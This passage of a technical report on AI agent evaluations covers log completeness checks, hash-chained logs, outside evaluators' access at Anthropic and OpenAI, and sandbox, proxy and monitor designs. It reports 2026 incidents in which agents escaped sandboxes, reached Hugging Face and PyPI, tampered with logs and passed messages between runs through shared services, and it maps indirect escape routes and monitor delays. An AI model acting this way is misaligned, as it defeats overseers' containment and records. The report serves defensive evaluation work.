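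Graders typically record very little, but grading is the last chance to save evidence before the harness deletes the sandbox. If the harness saves a copy of the changed files then, a reviewer can still find the 40 pages, including the one with the fix. This takes little effort and requires no tracing, but it would not help if the script had deleted the pages before the copy was made.

### Joining the logs

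Suppose the harness log shows that the command started at 14:02:10 and returned at 14:02:31. The operating system's log shows a shell starting in the same container at 14:02:10, then a Python process started by that shell, then the connections. Each connection has a source port, a number that identifies the sending end. The network log lists the same port, destination and time, so the evaluator can match the two entries and add the site's name.

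The result is 40 rows, all linked to the same tool call. Even if an evaluator counts the transcript's entry for the command as the record of one request, the other 39 requests have no entry. The new files and the extra process are also missing from the transcript.

Matching by time alone is less reliable. Suppose the script leaves a helper process running, and the helper makes the last two requests at 14:02:33. By then the agent is reading a file, and matching by time would attribute those requests to the file read. The operating system's log records which process started the helper, so the evaluator can trace it back to the script. But process numbers repeat across containers and over time, so the log must also include the container's identity and each process's start time.

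Counting connections can also underestimate the number of requests, because many programs send several requests over one connection. The example assumes a new connection for every page. If all 40 pages came from one site, the network log might contain only a single encrypted connection with an unusually large download. To count the requests, the evaluator has to record them before encryption or decrypt them at the proxy.

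### A common format

Logs are easier to join if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does, has conventions for generative AI that define fields for the model, the type of operation, the tool, the tool call's identifier and the number of tokens. It records each action as a "span" with a start time, an end time and a link to the action that caused it. Evaluators can therefore trace a web request to the tool call that led to it, even if different programs recorded them.

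A shared format does not record anything by itself. The 40 requests would appear in the log only if the script, or a tracer beneath it, recorded them as spans, and an ordinary project script would not. The conventions also make it optional to store the text of prompts, answers and tool results, because that text may be sensitive, so a log can follow the conventions and still omit what an evaluator most wants to read. In Nian and colleagues' terms, a common format can improve the fidelity of each entry, but coverage depends on where the recorders are.

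### Four completeness checks

The most direct check is to match every outgoing connection to a logged tool call. Suppose an evaluation produces 5,000 connections and 4,930 of them match a logged call. Of the other 70, 60 are a program's automatic update checks. Evaluators should investigate the remaining ten before publishing the score.

The same check is also useful in the other direction. If the transcript shows that the agent downloaded a package but the network log shows no connection, the package may have come from a local copy, or the recorder may have failed. An evaluator who only looks for unexplained connections won't notice if the network log stopped recording halfway through. Neither direction catches a provider-side search, which produces no connection from the sandbox.

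Evaluators can use the provider's bill to help check whether a log is complete by comparing the total tokens logged with the total billed. If the log contains 4.0 million tokens and the provider billed 4.6 million, 13% of the billed tokens are missing from the log. They might belong to retries, sub-agents or summaries written during compaction. If the provider charges for each web search, evaluators can also compare the number of searches billed with the number logged.

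Comparing the log with the provider's bill works best if each evaluation has its own account key, since otherwise the bill includes other work. Token counts are better to compare than costs, because discounts for repeated input change the price. This check would have exposed the double-counted model calls that Liu found in HAL. Equal totals don't prove that the log is complete, because a missing call and a duplicate can cancel out. Matching each logged response to the provider's identifier for it avoids this problem.

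An evaluator should also compare the number of runs started with the number stored, which requires numbering each run before it begins. If 500 runs started and the archive holds 488, of which 300 passed, the reported pass rate is 61.5%. With the 12 missing runs included, it could be anywhere from 60% (if they all failed) to 62.4% (if they all passed). The range is small, but the missing runs could matter much more for safety, because long runs are more likely to crash or exceed a storage limit, and the worst behaviour in the network incidents took place in long runs.

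A list of every cybersecurity run would also have shown Anthropic in July that its first search for break-ins had left some out.

### Planting known events

These three checks reveal disagreements between records, so they can't detect an event that is missing from all of them. An evaluator can estimate how often that happens by planting events and counting how many the log contains.

If an evaluator makes 200 harmless network requests from inside test sandboxes and finds 190 in the log, the estimated capture rate is 95%, with a 95% interval of roughly 91% to 97%. The evaluator should start the requests from a command in the sandbox so that they take the same path as the agent's own. The requests should also vary in kind. If 190 are ordinary web requests and ten use another type of connection, a 95% capture rate could mean that the log misses every request of the second type.

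Planting events in separate runs is safer because they cannot affect an agent's behaviour or score there. But the recorder may perform worse under the heavier load of a real run. Some tracers drop events when a program produces them too quickly, so the log should also include a count of dropped events if the tracer provides one.

The capture rate also affects the upper limit on cheating after n clean transcripts, 3 / (n × s), where s is the judge's sensitivity. If the harness records only a share k of the relevant events, the limit becomes

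3 / (n × k × s)

With 200 clean transcripts and a sensitivity of 70%, the limit is 2.3% if k is 0.95 and 4.3% if k is 0.5. The formula is less reliable the less the planted events resemble real cheating. For example, a capture rate measured on web requests would not apply to an answer left in a shared file.

Two independent logs can also give an estimate without planted events. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose the operating system's log contains 380 connections, the network log contains 360, and 342 appear in both. The estimated total is

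380 × 360 / 342 = 400

The two logs together contain 398 different connections, so about two are probably missing from both. This estimate assumes that a connection missing from one log is no more likely to be missing from the other. That may well be false, because both recorders can miss an unusual kind of traffic for the same reason. If so, the real number of missing connections is higher.

### Hash chains

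A log that was complete when written can change later. Someone may delete an embarrassing entry, a program may overwrite one, or an agent may tamper with the files, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do.

An append-only log lets programs add entries but not edit or remove them. A hash chain lets a reader check that nobody has. A hash function H turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length string. The same input always gives the same string, and with a good function nobody can in practice find two inputs that share one. For the i-th entry, e(i), the log stores

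h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

so each hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it. The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0).

Suppose a log has 1,000 entries, and each entry's hash includes the hash before it. If someone changes entry 500, its hash and every later hash change. A reader who recalculates the chain will get a different h(1000) from the one originally stored.

The person who changed the entry could also recalculate all the later hashes, which would make the chain consistent and leave a reader no way to detect the change. To prevent this, the evaluator has to send the latest hash to someone else at regular intervals. If METR received h(600) at three o'clock, it could prove any later change to the first 600 entries. It could also detect a log cut short at entry 550, which would otherwise pass as a valid shorter chain.

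In practice, a hash does not reveal the log's contents. A model company could therefore keep its transcripts secret, deposit their hashes with an outside evaluator every hour at little cost, and later prove that any transcripts it handed over were the originals.

The chain protects only what the harness wrote. If the script's 40 requests never reached the log, the chain over the remaining entries would still verify. It would also have verified HAL's mixed-up lists of actions, because those entries were wrong when they were written. Numbering entries at the recorder, before they travel to storage, also reveals entries lost on the way. If entry 212 follows entry 210, entry 211 was lost. An event that the recorder never captured gets no number, so it leaves no gap.

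### What fuller records cost

Encryption is the main technical obstacle. To read encrypted requests at the boundary, the evaluator has to make programs in the sandbox trust a proxy that decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again. Some programs reject such connections, so an installation may fail and the agent may get a low score for reasons unrelated to its skill. The evaluator can avoid this problem by using a tracer to record the text inside the program before it is encrypted. But the tracer works only with the encryption libraries it supports, and it may miss traffic from a program with its own built-in encryption.

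Logging every full request takes a lot of storage because the model receives the whole history again at every step. If an agent makes 1,000 model calls and each adds 200 tokens, the messages total 200,000 tokens, or less than a megabyte of text, but the full requests total about 100 million tokens, or roughly 400 megabytes. Inspect avoids storing every full request by default. Storing each message once, with a list of the messages in each request, preserves nearly the same information in far less space. Operating-system logs also need to be selective, because building a large program can open hundreds of thousands of files. Process starts, network connections and changed files are probably the best things to keep.

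Fuller logs also contain more secrets, which can include passwords, access keys and personal data, particularly if an agent has entered a real system. A log of Claude Opus 4.7's runs, for instance, may hold some of the user data the model took from a real company. Deleting such data protects the people concerned but removes evidence of what happened. A reasonable compromise is to store the sensitive text separately, limit who can read it, and keep the time, size and hash of each item in the main log.

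Publishing logs can spoil the test. A complete transcript of a solved task contains the solution, and a later agent with web access may find it. Kirgis and colleagues list web agents that opened benchmark datasets on Hugging Face during a test. They also note that leaderboards such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench have begun releasing logs, which lets outsiders check the scores. Evaluators can allow outside checks without exposing solutions while the tasks are in use if they give the logs to reviewers immediately and publish them when they retire the tasks.

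Recording slows the agent. *AgentSight* reports an overhead of less than 3%. At 3%, an agent with a ten-hour limit would lose about 18 minutes, which could change the outcome of a few tasks that run close to the limit. Evaluators can check for this effect by running some tasks with and without the recorder. The slowdown seems acceptable for most evaluations, and process and network logs would be a sensible minimum wherever an agent can run its own code.

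### Outside evaluators' access to the records

All these checks require access to the logs, many of which the model companies hold. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had employee-like access. The company supplied equipment and workspace to the six people involved, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

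On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The details vary, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show:

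| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff, with employee-like access | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems | Six weeks, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many past transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
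| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results about internal-only models |

METR's planned work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. METR will have transcripts and monitoring records from that run and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

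OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the promise has not been met.

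An assessor who receives a selection of transcripts can search them for cheating but can't count the runs that the company left out. Someone with an employee's access may be able to look up the full list of runs, the bills and the network logs. Transluce's list of agreed materials does not mention network or system logs. Transluce can ask for more, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers will at least learn about some of the gaps.

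Apollo Research also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Outsiders often first learn that a log exists through conversations, so this rule makes Apollo's access to the underlying records more important.

Security is one argument against giving outsiders everything. Anthropic argues that some of the information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and, in May, tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that no sensitive information was accessed. According to *How we protect confidential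 information* (2026), METR sorts information into six levels, and only the researchers directly involved learn about unreleased models.

Having outside evaluators work on a company's own equipment reduces this risk, since the records stay inside the company, but it also gives the company control of the machines they use to check its claims. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were not yet any standards for what such evaluators should have access to or how they should report.

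### What METR has published since

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it described all the redactions that were important to its conclusions.

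The other assessment, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Over eleven weeks, METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

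Readers can learn from METR's statement that the gap exists and roughly how serious it is, which is more than they can learn from most logs, but they cannot check the estimate themselves. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, before these reports came out. The argument is strongest for an estimate like this one, where the method is new and experts could reasonably reach different numbers from the same data. It is weaker for a simple factual question, such as whether an agent contacted an outside server, because a trusted evaluator could answer it without publishing the log.

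METR is also investigating Claude's four break-ins. According to Anthropic, the agreement covers interviews with employees, who may share confidential information, and transcripts from outside the incident period. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. Anthropic has released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so anyone can examine Anthropic's interpretation of what the model wrote. The transcript alone will not show whether the run caused any traffic that the harness did not record.

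Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, requested an unredacted copy of METR's report on research speed. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined on Anthropic's behalf because the information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply of the same date and title, Byrne (2026) argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

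## Sandbox designs that remove unobserved routes

Evaluators often cannot get logs showing whether an agent contacted an outside server, but they need those logs much less if the sandbox has no connection to outside servers. Anthropic calls this approach containment, which limits what an agent can do instead of supervising what it does. Containment can also stop runs from exchanging files and keep hidden tests away from the agent.

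Closing a sandbox may deprive an agent of things it would have in ordinary use, which is partly why UK AISI had left its cyber ranges connected to the internet.

### Tools, host and network

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) introduced three kinds of sandbox for Inspect. Docker Compose runs small groups of containers, Kubernetes manages more complex environments, and Proxmox runs virtual machines for high-risk tests. Inspect runs outside each sandbox and sends commands into it. UK AISI has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt these sandboxes.

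UK AISI's protocol for choosing a sandbox has separate scales for tooling, host and network. Tooling covers which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host covers how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on, and network covers which other systems the agent can contact. The agent fixing the date library has to run code, but it could use an ordinary container with no network access if the evaluator installed the missing package beforehand.

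The separate scales help because a sandbox can be strong in one respect and open in another. UK AISI's cyber ranges, for example, ran in virtual machines but had an open network. Provider-side tools can also leave a sandbox open. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a reference page for Inspect, warns that a container's network setting does not affect tools that run elsewhere, such as web search. METR's *Isolation Levels* advises evaluators to treat enabling a provider-side tool as granting network access.

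The protocol lets the people running each test choose the level of isolation, and UK AISI's June 2026 engineering playbook likewise recommends matching containment to the risk of the work. How well this works depends on how accurately testers estimate the risk, and they have to revise their estimates as models improve.

### Denying connections by default

METR runs evaluations on Hawk, its platform for Inspect. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a Hawk sandbox with no network settings can reach only the other containers in the same run and the service that looks up their addresses. Evaluators must request any further access. This default prevents the kind of unintended internet access that allowed Anthropic's break-ins. It also blocks traffic that evaluators may not have thought about, such as an installer's downloads or a background process's requests.

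Evaluators can lose this protection by accident. If they don't supply a Docker setup file, Inspect generates one that turns the network off. An evaluator who writes a file just to raise the memory limit replaces the whole generated setup, and Docker allows outgoing internet connections by default. The transcripts would look the same until an agent used the connection.

Hawk's strict setting makes this mistake harder to make. If a task's files request internet access and the evaluator has allowed none, Hawk displays an error and does not start the evaluation. If the evaluator has allowed some sites, Hawk drops any others the files request without displaying an error, and the agent's connections to them fail during the run. In strict mode, Hawk also starts the evaluation only if it can apply all of its other controls.

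A sandbox that blocks direct connections still leaves a way out if it can reach a service with its own connections. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the agents had no direct internet access but got out through the shared package cache. OpenAI concluded that its restrictions also had to cover such indirect routes.

### Permitting named sites through a proxy

When a task needs something from outside the sandbox, the evaluator can send all traffic through a proxy that forwards requests to listed sites and blocks the rest. For ordinary listed sites, Hawk's proxy accepts only the kinds of request that programs use to read pages. An agent can therefore install a package from PyPI but can't publish one there in the normal way, and it can copy a project from GitHub but can't send changes back. If a site requires a password, the proxy adds it after the request leaves the sandbox, so the agent never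 has it.

The proxy also logs the site, page and result of each request it forwards, which is more than a log of encrypted connections contains. METR warns that the proxy's log can lose records, but the blocking still works when records are lost.

An agent can still send out information by putting it in the address of a page it requests, and a website may change something in response to an ordinary page request. A permitted site can also contain the answer, as PyPI does for the date library.

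Programs that ignore the proxy settings can't reach even the permitted sites. If the agent depends on such a program, its failure may look like a lack of skill.

### Stored copies of web pages

An evaluator can replace the live web with saved pages. When the agent requests a page, the software returns the saved version, or an error if there is none. The agent can't harm outside organisations or leave messages for later runs, and the evaluator has the exact text the agent read. The pages also stay the same across runs. Terminal-Bench 2 dropped a task that relied on downloading a YouTube video because the task was not reproducible, according to Snorkel AI, a company that contributes to the benchmark.

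Saved pages may include answers to the test, but the evaluator can search the whole collection for them before any agent runs, which is impossible with the live web.

Missing pages are harder to fix. Suppose a question requires five particular pages, and the collection has an independent 90% chance of containing each one. All five would be present in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of cases, so a perfect agent with no other way to find the answer would score 59% on such questions. The evaluator could add the pages that agents requested in earlier trials, but this would favour new agents that search like the old ones.

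A service with "cache" in its name may still forward live requests to outside sites. OpenAI's research environment included WebCache, which gave some runs access to internet content under central controls. According to OpenAI's timeline of the incident, agents used WebCache on 26 May to add a file to a Hugging Face repository, so it was passing on live requests, including ones that changed an outside site. Before relying on such a service, an evaluator should find out what it does when asked for a page it has not stored, and whether it forwards requests that do more than read. OpenAI's new rules still permit live fetching through a cached service for some research, case by case.

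### A fresh cache and credential for each run

If every run has its own package cache, agents can't use the cache to pass messages between runs. A shared read-only cache also prevents this, and it avoids downloading every package again for each run. Giving each run a separate credential limits what an agent can do with a stolen one. If a credential turns up somewhere unexpected, the evaluator also knows which run it came from.

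Changing the credentials alone is not enough. After new runs lost the shared credential, OpenAI's agents were still able to set up a second message board because they could write to a service that other runs could read.

Hawk blocks network connections between runs. Inspect creates a new sandbox for each attempt. By default, it also stops Docker containers from writing to folders on the host machine, since an agent could use that access to change the setup of later runs.

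Neither system can keep runs apart on a public website where agents can post. Hawk's runs also share one public IP address, so the address doesn't identify which run contacted a website. A site that limits requests per address may block one run because of another's traffic.

### Keeping the answers out of the sandbox

For tasks based on real projects, the safest sandbox image is one that never contained the fix. To build it, the evaluator exports the files as they were before the fix and starts a new project history from them. Evaluators can also remove later commits from a full copy, but they can more easily miss something, as happened with SWE-bench Multilingual. Either way, they can search the finished image for lines from the fix. The agent may still find the fix in a newer package or online, or remember it from training.

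Hidden tests should be in a separate environment from the agent. Hawk lets an evaluator put them in a container that has no network access but that the harness can still reach. When the agent finishes, the harness copies the agent's changes into that container and runs the tests. The agent can't read or edit the tests while it works.

The agent's code can still tamper with the tests if it runs with permission to change files. Course slides from UT Austin give the example of a student whose submitted program rewrites the homework tests so that they all pass. The tampering happens during grading, so hiding the tests beforehand does not prevent it. A safer design runs the submitted code in one container and compares its output with the expected answers in another.

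Some tasks are hard to grade outside the agent's container. Terminal-Bench's tests check the container's final state, which may include a running server or a changed system setting. Copying a few files to a clean container would lose part of what the agent was asked to produce.

### Checks before the run

Trying to connect to an outside address from inside the sandbox is a quick test for an open connection, but it doesn't show whether an agent could find a less obvious way out. In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to have the model probe the sandbox first. The model looks for weaknesses in the configuration, then tries to escape under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. During this test, the sandbox should have no internet access and ideally be inside a second sandbox.

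Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs. If 300 independent attempts to escape all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be about 1% (by the 3/n rule for clean transcripts). At that rate, 1,000 runs would produce about ten escapes. Agents in ordinary runs aren't told to escape, so the number should be lower, unless the model held back during the test.

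In UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers probed a sandbox by asking an open-source agent called OpenClaw to learn what it could from inside. The sandbox blocked all outside access except to language models through internal proxies. The agent still named the institute, inferred an employee's full name and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. It also concluded that it was being evaluated, which could change how an agent behaves.

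Many evaluators will have to set up escape tests themselves. Hawk does not yet run one automatically, so METR tells users to read the final network settings before a sensitive run. UK AISI has published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of agents' ability to break out of containers.

Evaluators should also confirm that the task is solvable. The best check is to carry out the intended solution inside the finished sandbox, under the agent's network rules and time limit. A solution that worked on the designer's laptop may need a download that the sandbox blocks. Someone should also compare the solution with the prompt, because prompts sometimes led UK AISI's agents to think a solvable task was unsolvable.

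Anthropic also asks its partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." That instruction still makes sense if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" would be false.

### Monitors that can stop a run

A live monitor is useful when a task needs a connection that the evaluator can't remove. Anthropic's monitor checks each action before it happens. If an agent aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

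OpenAI's monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so an agent could keep working for up to an hour. The Mythos 5 agent that uploaded a package to PyPI took 1,881 actions, and the runs in those incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so it would have taken about 55 to 190 actions in an hour. A pause after an hour would have been soon enough to prevent the upload, which came more than 1,300 actions after the agent first reached the internet, but it would be too late for an agent that does harm in its first few steps.

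Stopping runs automatically can also distort scores. If a monitor wrongly stops an honest agent with probability f at each action, the agent completes n actions with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, assuming the errors are independent. At one false alarm per 10,000 actions, about 2% of honest 200-action runs would end early, compared with 17% of 1,881-action runs. An evaluator who counted stopped runs as failures would understate the agent's ability, mostly on the longest tasks. It would be better to report stopped runs separately and have someone check each one.

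### Changes announced after the 2026 incidents

UK AISI announced its changes on 4 August, Anthropic on 31 August, and OpenAI in its technical report that month. All three described a mixture of finished and unfinished work:

| Organisation | In place when announced | Under way or planned |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Detailed network controls in all evaluations except cyber ranges | Network controls for cyber ranges, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |
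| Anthropic | Live monitor for internal hacking tests, stronger isolation for high-risk ones, new practices for outside testers | More attempts to break its virtual machines, repair of faulty sandbox settings, an updated monitor for some training environments |
| OpenAI | Virtual machines and two layers of network isolation required for high-risk code, wider monitoring of reasoning | Narrower outgoing access across research systems, replacement of some shared services, automated security tests, a tool to halt evaluations across the company |

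OpenAI's column is the hardest to fill in because its report lists everything under the heading "Changes made", but the wording varies from "are prohibited" and "is required" to "is being restricted" and "is developing". Even when something is required, existing systems may not all meet the requirement yet.

In its account of what had gone wrong, Anthropic said it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it usually ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Its review of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandboxes to reach outside resources. The review did find that models had used several faulty settings, but none of these led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

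OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a useful test, but OpenAI designed the expanded monitoring after learning about the breach, so it may work less well on an unfamiliar incident.

### What closed sandboxes can understate

UK AISI connected its cyber ranges to the internet for realism and to let agents download tools. Installing tools in advance is only a partial substitute because, as UK AISI noted when it released its toolkit, it is hard to predict which tools a model may need. An agent without the right tool might fail at an attack it could carry out in practice, which would make a dangerous model look safe.

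Much of the realism UK AISI wanted doesn't require the internet, though. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute moved beyond capture-the-flag exercises because they were too simple and rarely included realistic defences. Its ranges added varied operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software, all of which can run on a closed network.

Coding tests confirm that a faulty environment can lower scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2. After repairs, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, while their ranking barely changed. Some defects were in the instructions or tests, so the environment accounts for only part of the increase. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), the largest gains were on tasks that had failed because outside software had changed,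 resources did not match or the task was badly specified. After the repairs, at least one agent could solve every task.

Frozen copies of the outside software would have prevented some of those failures. The evidence therefore supports giving agents the tools they need, but it doesn't show that they need a live connection to get them.

Memory and processing limits can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a 2026 experiment that ran Terminal-Bench 2 under six resource settings with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, which stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

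Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Raising the limit to three times the recommended level reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but any change in the score was within chance variation, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a pass, more than 2 points of that rise must have come from something else. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a full set of data-science tools and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory.

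In 10 attempts at each of 227 SWE-bench problems, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. A single attempt per problem would probably not reveal an effect this small. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

Stronger isolation can bring these limits. On one of Hawk's more secure sandboxes, programs can't exceed their assigned memory or processing power even briefly, which resembles the strictest setting in Anthropic's experiment. METR also lists browsers that fail there because they try to create their own sandbox, and its strict mode rejects tasks that need a graphics processor unless the evaluator accepts weaker isolation. An evaluator who moves a benchmark to a more secure sandbox should therefore rerun an older model in both environments before attributing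 a lower score to the new model.

Anthropic recommends giving each container a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. Terminal-Bench used this method to set resources for version 4.0, which also allows eight hours for every task. Frontier models now rarely or never run out of time on it.

### One research task in three settings

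Suppose an evaluator asks an agent how much a water company's leakage fell between 2019 and 2024. The six annual reports contain the figures, but the company changed its definition of leakage in 2022. Only a note on the regulator's website explains how to convert the older figures.

| Setting | What the agent has | What the test can measure | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | A folder with the six reports and the regulator's note | Reading, noticing the new definition and calculating the change | Whether the agent would have found the note |
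| Recorded copy | A search tool and 20,000 saved pages, including the reports and the note | Searching and choosing between sources, under the same conditions for every agent | Use of pages that nobody saved, or behaviour on working forms and login pages |
| Live but filtered | Current pages from listed sites, with posting blocked | Handling of moved pages and new information, and attempts to post or reach other sites | Research across the whole web, or an exact comparison with next month's runs |

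Running the same agent in more than one setting helps explain its failures. If it passes 80 of 100 tasks offline and 60 with the recorded copy, most of the difference probably comes from having to find the sources. If it then passes 55 with the live sites, the further drop could easily be due to chance. The log of refused requests would show whether the filter had blocked a useful page.

None of the three settings shows what would happen if the agent submitted a false request for data through the company's contact form. The offline folder has no form, the saved page has no server to receive the request, and the filter blocks the submission. The evaluator could build a working imitation of the company's website inside the sandbox, with a form that records what the agent sends without delivering it to anyone.
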